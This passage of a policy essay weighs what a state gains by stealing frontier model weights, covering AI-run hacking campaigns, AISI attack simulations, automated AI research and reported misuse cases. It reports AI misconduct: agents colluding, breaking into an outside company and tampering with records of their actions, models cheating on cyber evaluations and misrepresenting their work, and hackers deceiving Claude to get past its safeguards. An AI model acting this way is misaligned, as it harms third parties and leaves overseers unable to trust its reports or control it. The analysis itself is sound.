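GTG-1002 used Claude through accounts and did not have the model's weights. Its operators had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work, and they lost access once Anthropic noticed them. A stolen copy on the group's own computers would have removed both problems. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that state hackers would choose an American service whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than any model they could run privately. If so, the group was well organized but lacked a good model, and theft adds most in that situation under both the strong and the weak version of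 the argument.

Smaller groups have since taken up the same approach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals, an activist and Russian spies running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Free software now provides much of what GTG-1002's programmers had to build. Two Chinese undergraduates ran a system that found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

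If undergraduates can do this with ordinary accounts, a state hardly needs to steal weights to do it. Any gain from theft would have to come from the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the hacking groups in its report all used weaker ones.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI tested how well AI models can attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

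AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and six with about 26 to 88 percent, so the newer version may be no better than the old. The rise in the average from 16 steps to 22 is stronger evidence of progress because the average also counts the failed attempts. Later in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation, according to The Decoder.

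Open-weight models did worse. GLM-5.2 lagged by up to seven months, as described earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI cautions that this lag does not predict whether open models will match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If matching that jump takes them longer, a stolen Mythos would keep its lead for longer than the usual lag.

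A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no defenders watching it and no defensive software, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose a model would complete the attack 60 percent of the time if nobody interfered, and a defender has the same independent chance of noticing and stopping it at each of the 32 steps.

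| Chance that a defender stops the attack at each step | Chance that nobody stops it in 32 steps | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 72 percent | 43 percent |
| 5 percent | 19 percent | 12 percent |
| 10 percent | 3 percent | 2 percent |

Human hackers run the same risk, so these figures do not show that the model is worse than a human team. But they do mean that a model with a high score on an undefended network could get almost any result on a defended one.

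AISI said it would build simulations with active defences, but its blog had announced no results from one by October 26, 2026. The security firm Irregular has come closer to testing this. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Its average score on finding and exploiting flaws was 100 percent, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on evading detection was 52 percent, up from only 51. The UK government, which is trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

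Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and the victim of the theft still has them. If American defenders use Mythos to repair their own networks before the thief searches them, the thief will find fewer flaws. The stolen model gives the largest advantage against organizations that are slow to repair their systems, so the defender's adoption lag matters here as much as the attacker's.

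A small unit can break in and copy documents for years without help, but other offices have to read and use them. In a war, the unit might disable a port's computers, which would help a navy most on the day the enemy's ships needed the port. Timing the attack that way requires planning with commanders of other forces, which brings back the organizational demands described in earlier sections. The case for a small unit is therefore strongest for espionage and for preparing attacks in peacetime.

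### Using the model for AI research

A rival could instead give the weights to one of its own AI laboratories, so its armed forces would not have to adopt anything. The laboratory would use the model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next model.

American companies already use AI for AI research and development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that they completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The best systems now finish research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from tasks that took experts seconds in 2023. One automated pipeline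 produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference.

Using a stolen model for AI research could bring benefits that outlast the model. A thief cannot train the next version from the weights alone, but if the stolen copy helps the thief's engineers find a cheaper way to train models, they keep that method after open-weight models have overtaken the copy. A six-month lead could then have lasting effects, unlike in translation or staff work.

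Chan and colleagues also consider a larger possibility, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, so that progress speeds up by itself. This would depend on the returns to research effort, written *r*. Each advance adds to the automated workforce, but further advances become harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress slows. If *r* is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. An analysis of historical data by Ho and Whitfill gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

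That calculation assumes full automation of AI research, which no company has achieved. The companies' own figures on code and supervised work measure how much the systems do, not how much faster research goes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that success on benchmarks may not make researchers more productive. They add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) likewise finds it unclear how well systems that improve themselves can make frontier AI research more efficient.

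A thief's more immediate problem is chips, which a laboratory needs both to run the model and to run the experiments the model proposes. Suppose a research project takes four weeks of coding and analysis and six weeks of waiting for experiments. If the stolen model does the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks instead of ten, and the laboratory works about 1.6 times as fast. A rival with half as many chips would wait 12 weeks for the same experiments. The model would shorten its projects from 16 weeks to 12.4, making it only about 1.3 times as fast. The rival would therefore gain less from the same model, even before setting aside chips to run it.

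Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether better methods could reduce the need for large experiments. They note that a large training run can take three months or more. A thief with a six-month lead could therefore complete at most two before open models caught up with the stolen one.

Chinese laboratories already use American models for research through resold accounts. Theft would give them a stronger model, with no limits on use and no developer monitoring their queries. But the state would have to share its secret with a company's engineers.

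Faster research gives the rival better models sooner, but this does not by itself make its armed forces stronger, because an army that could not use the stolen model well would have the same trouble with its successors. There are two exceptions. In uses such as cyber operations, a small unit can adopt each new model as it arrives. Later models may also become good enough to do much of the work of adoption.

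### Models that do the organization's work

A capable model can do much of the work that makes up a force's organizational capital, including repairing data, connecting old systems, and drafting plans and training material. Adoption capacity theory treats this capital as something a force has to build up over years. If the model does these jobs well, a force that steals it also gains some of that capital and has less to build itself.

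*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes several such cases, in all of which people used the model through accounts. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write rocket guidance software. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. A team of three in China used Claude to gather intelligence on American directed-energy weapons and to write briefings for senior leaders, including a 23-page report. A procurement manager in Russia automated most of a purchasing clerk's work.

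The case closest to the PLA involves a Chinese defence researcher whom Anthropic linked to several research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for planning attacks on air defences, went through 12 versions, and at one point changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software also connected to a model the researcher ran on an internal network. One person, without a large programme, had built a tool that could use a stolen model.

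These examples are substantial, but they do not show a model replacing an organization. Anthropic chose them as notable cases and says they are not typical. The people building weapons already had the expertise and the hardware, and used Claude to add software. The Yemeni cell's test of a guided rocket apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

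Authority is one of four parts of adoption that are not software problems. A model cannot make the navy hand over its ship records, or let a brigade commander approve a strike without the party committee.

Military use also depends on trust, because a commander has to rely on the system when lives are at stake. The 2026 Hugging Face incident, which Chan and colleagues describe, gives reason for caution. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another, broke into an outside company and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A thief would have to investigate such behavior without the people who built the model, whose help OpenAI could draw on.

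A model can write and run tests, but it cannot supply the recordings and exercises that show which answers are correct. Models are also unreliable at checking their own work. GTG-1002's operators had to check what Claude told them, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Finally, if software does the work of a planning staff, some officers lose their posts or standing, so they have reason to resist it however good it is. Even the 18th Airborne Corps needed several years of exercises to reorganize its targeting around Maven.

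The strict version of the earlier formula can include this distinction if organization is split into technical work and authority, where authority also covers trust and careers. Power is then the lowest of the three scores for access, technical work and authority. Suppose theft raises a force's access from 4 to 9, and the model then raises its technical work from 3 to 7. The force's power doubles from 3 to 6 if its authority score is 6, but stays at 3 if its authority score is 3, because authority was also limiting it.

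The value of substitution depends on which shortage a force has. A force with a willing leadership and too few programmers could gain a great deal. PLA authors complain of both technical problems, such as old systems and incompatible formats, and organizational ones, such as departments that keep their data to themselves. A leadership that distrusted its officers might also try to bypass them by giving AI agents to a small central staff and taking decisions away from lower headquarters. Fewer people would have to agree, but the central staff would still depend on reports from those headquarters.

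### A trial with novices

The cleanest evidence on whether a model can replace skill comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group, of 77, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus.

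On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The group with models did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, but this difference just missed the usual standard of significance. People with models also tended to complete more steps of each task. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

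So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it cannot rule out a useful gain. But the result was far from what experts and skilled forecasters had predicted, which was that 27 percent of the group with models would finish, against 12 percent of the others. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. In the task of choosing DNA fragments, the models often gave wrong answers, which a novice may be unable to recognize.

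Part of this applies to a stolen model. Eight weeks of access to the strongest models available, with the classifiers off, did not turn beginners into competent practitioners. An army that gives a stolen model to untrained staff could have the same problem, because people who lack the basic knowledge don't know what to ask or when to doubt the answer. The same worry applies to an officer who cannot judge a situation and so cannot judge the model's account of it.

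The rest does not transfer easily. Laboratory work depends on the hands and eyes, whereas hacking, programming and staff work happen on a screen, where a model can do the task itself. The participants were beginners working alone, while a cyber unit or an AI laboratory has experts who can spot mistakes and help each other. The models tested are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Their trial supports the claim that a model does not replace skill, but it is weak evidence about how much a model helps people who are already skilled.

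### The uses compared

A stolen language model also adds little to tasks done by small specialised programs. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy exaggerates the importance of models that take enormous computing power to train. Ukraine's armed forces use modest chips to run models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. The Chinese dataset *Zhousidun* is meant for training programs to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. For uses like these, good data matters more than a frontier model. Gupta and Reddie put cyber operations in the same group, but AISI's results are evidence against this, since the largest closed models have done clearly better than the free ones.

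The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence so far. They apply to a rival with competent engineers, limited chips, and a stolen model about six months ahead of open models.

| Use of the stolen model | Money | Organizational change | Likely gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and office work | Low | Small | Small, because open-weight models already do much of it |
| Cyber espionage | Low | Small: one skilled unit | Large while the lead lasts, but uncertain against well-defended networks |
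| AI research | High: chips for agents and for experiments | None for the armed forces, some for the laboratory | Uncertain, possibly the largest of all, and smaller the fewer chips the rival has |
| Software for weapons | Low for the model, higher for hardware and field tests | Small: one design team | Moderate, since the code comes faster but the field tests do not |
| Planning attacks on fixed targets | Low | Moderate: a few headquarters have to share data | Moderate |
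| Connecting old systems and cleaning data | Low to moderate | Large: offices have to give up control of their records | Moderate if the shortage is of engineers, small if offices refuse |
| Targeting moving forces in battle | Moderate | Large: faster approval, shared sensors, tested systems | Small until the force has made those changes |
| Coordinating drone swarms | High, mostly for the drones | Very large | Small, because specialised programs do most of the work |
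| Teaching novices hands-on skills | Low | Small | No clear gain in the one large trial, which used older models |
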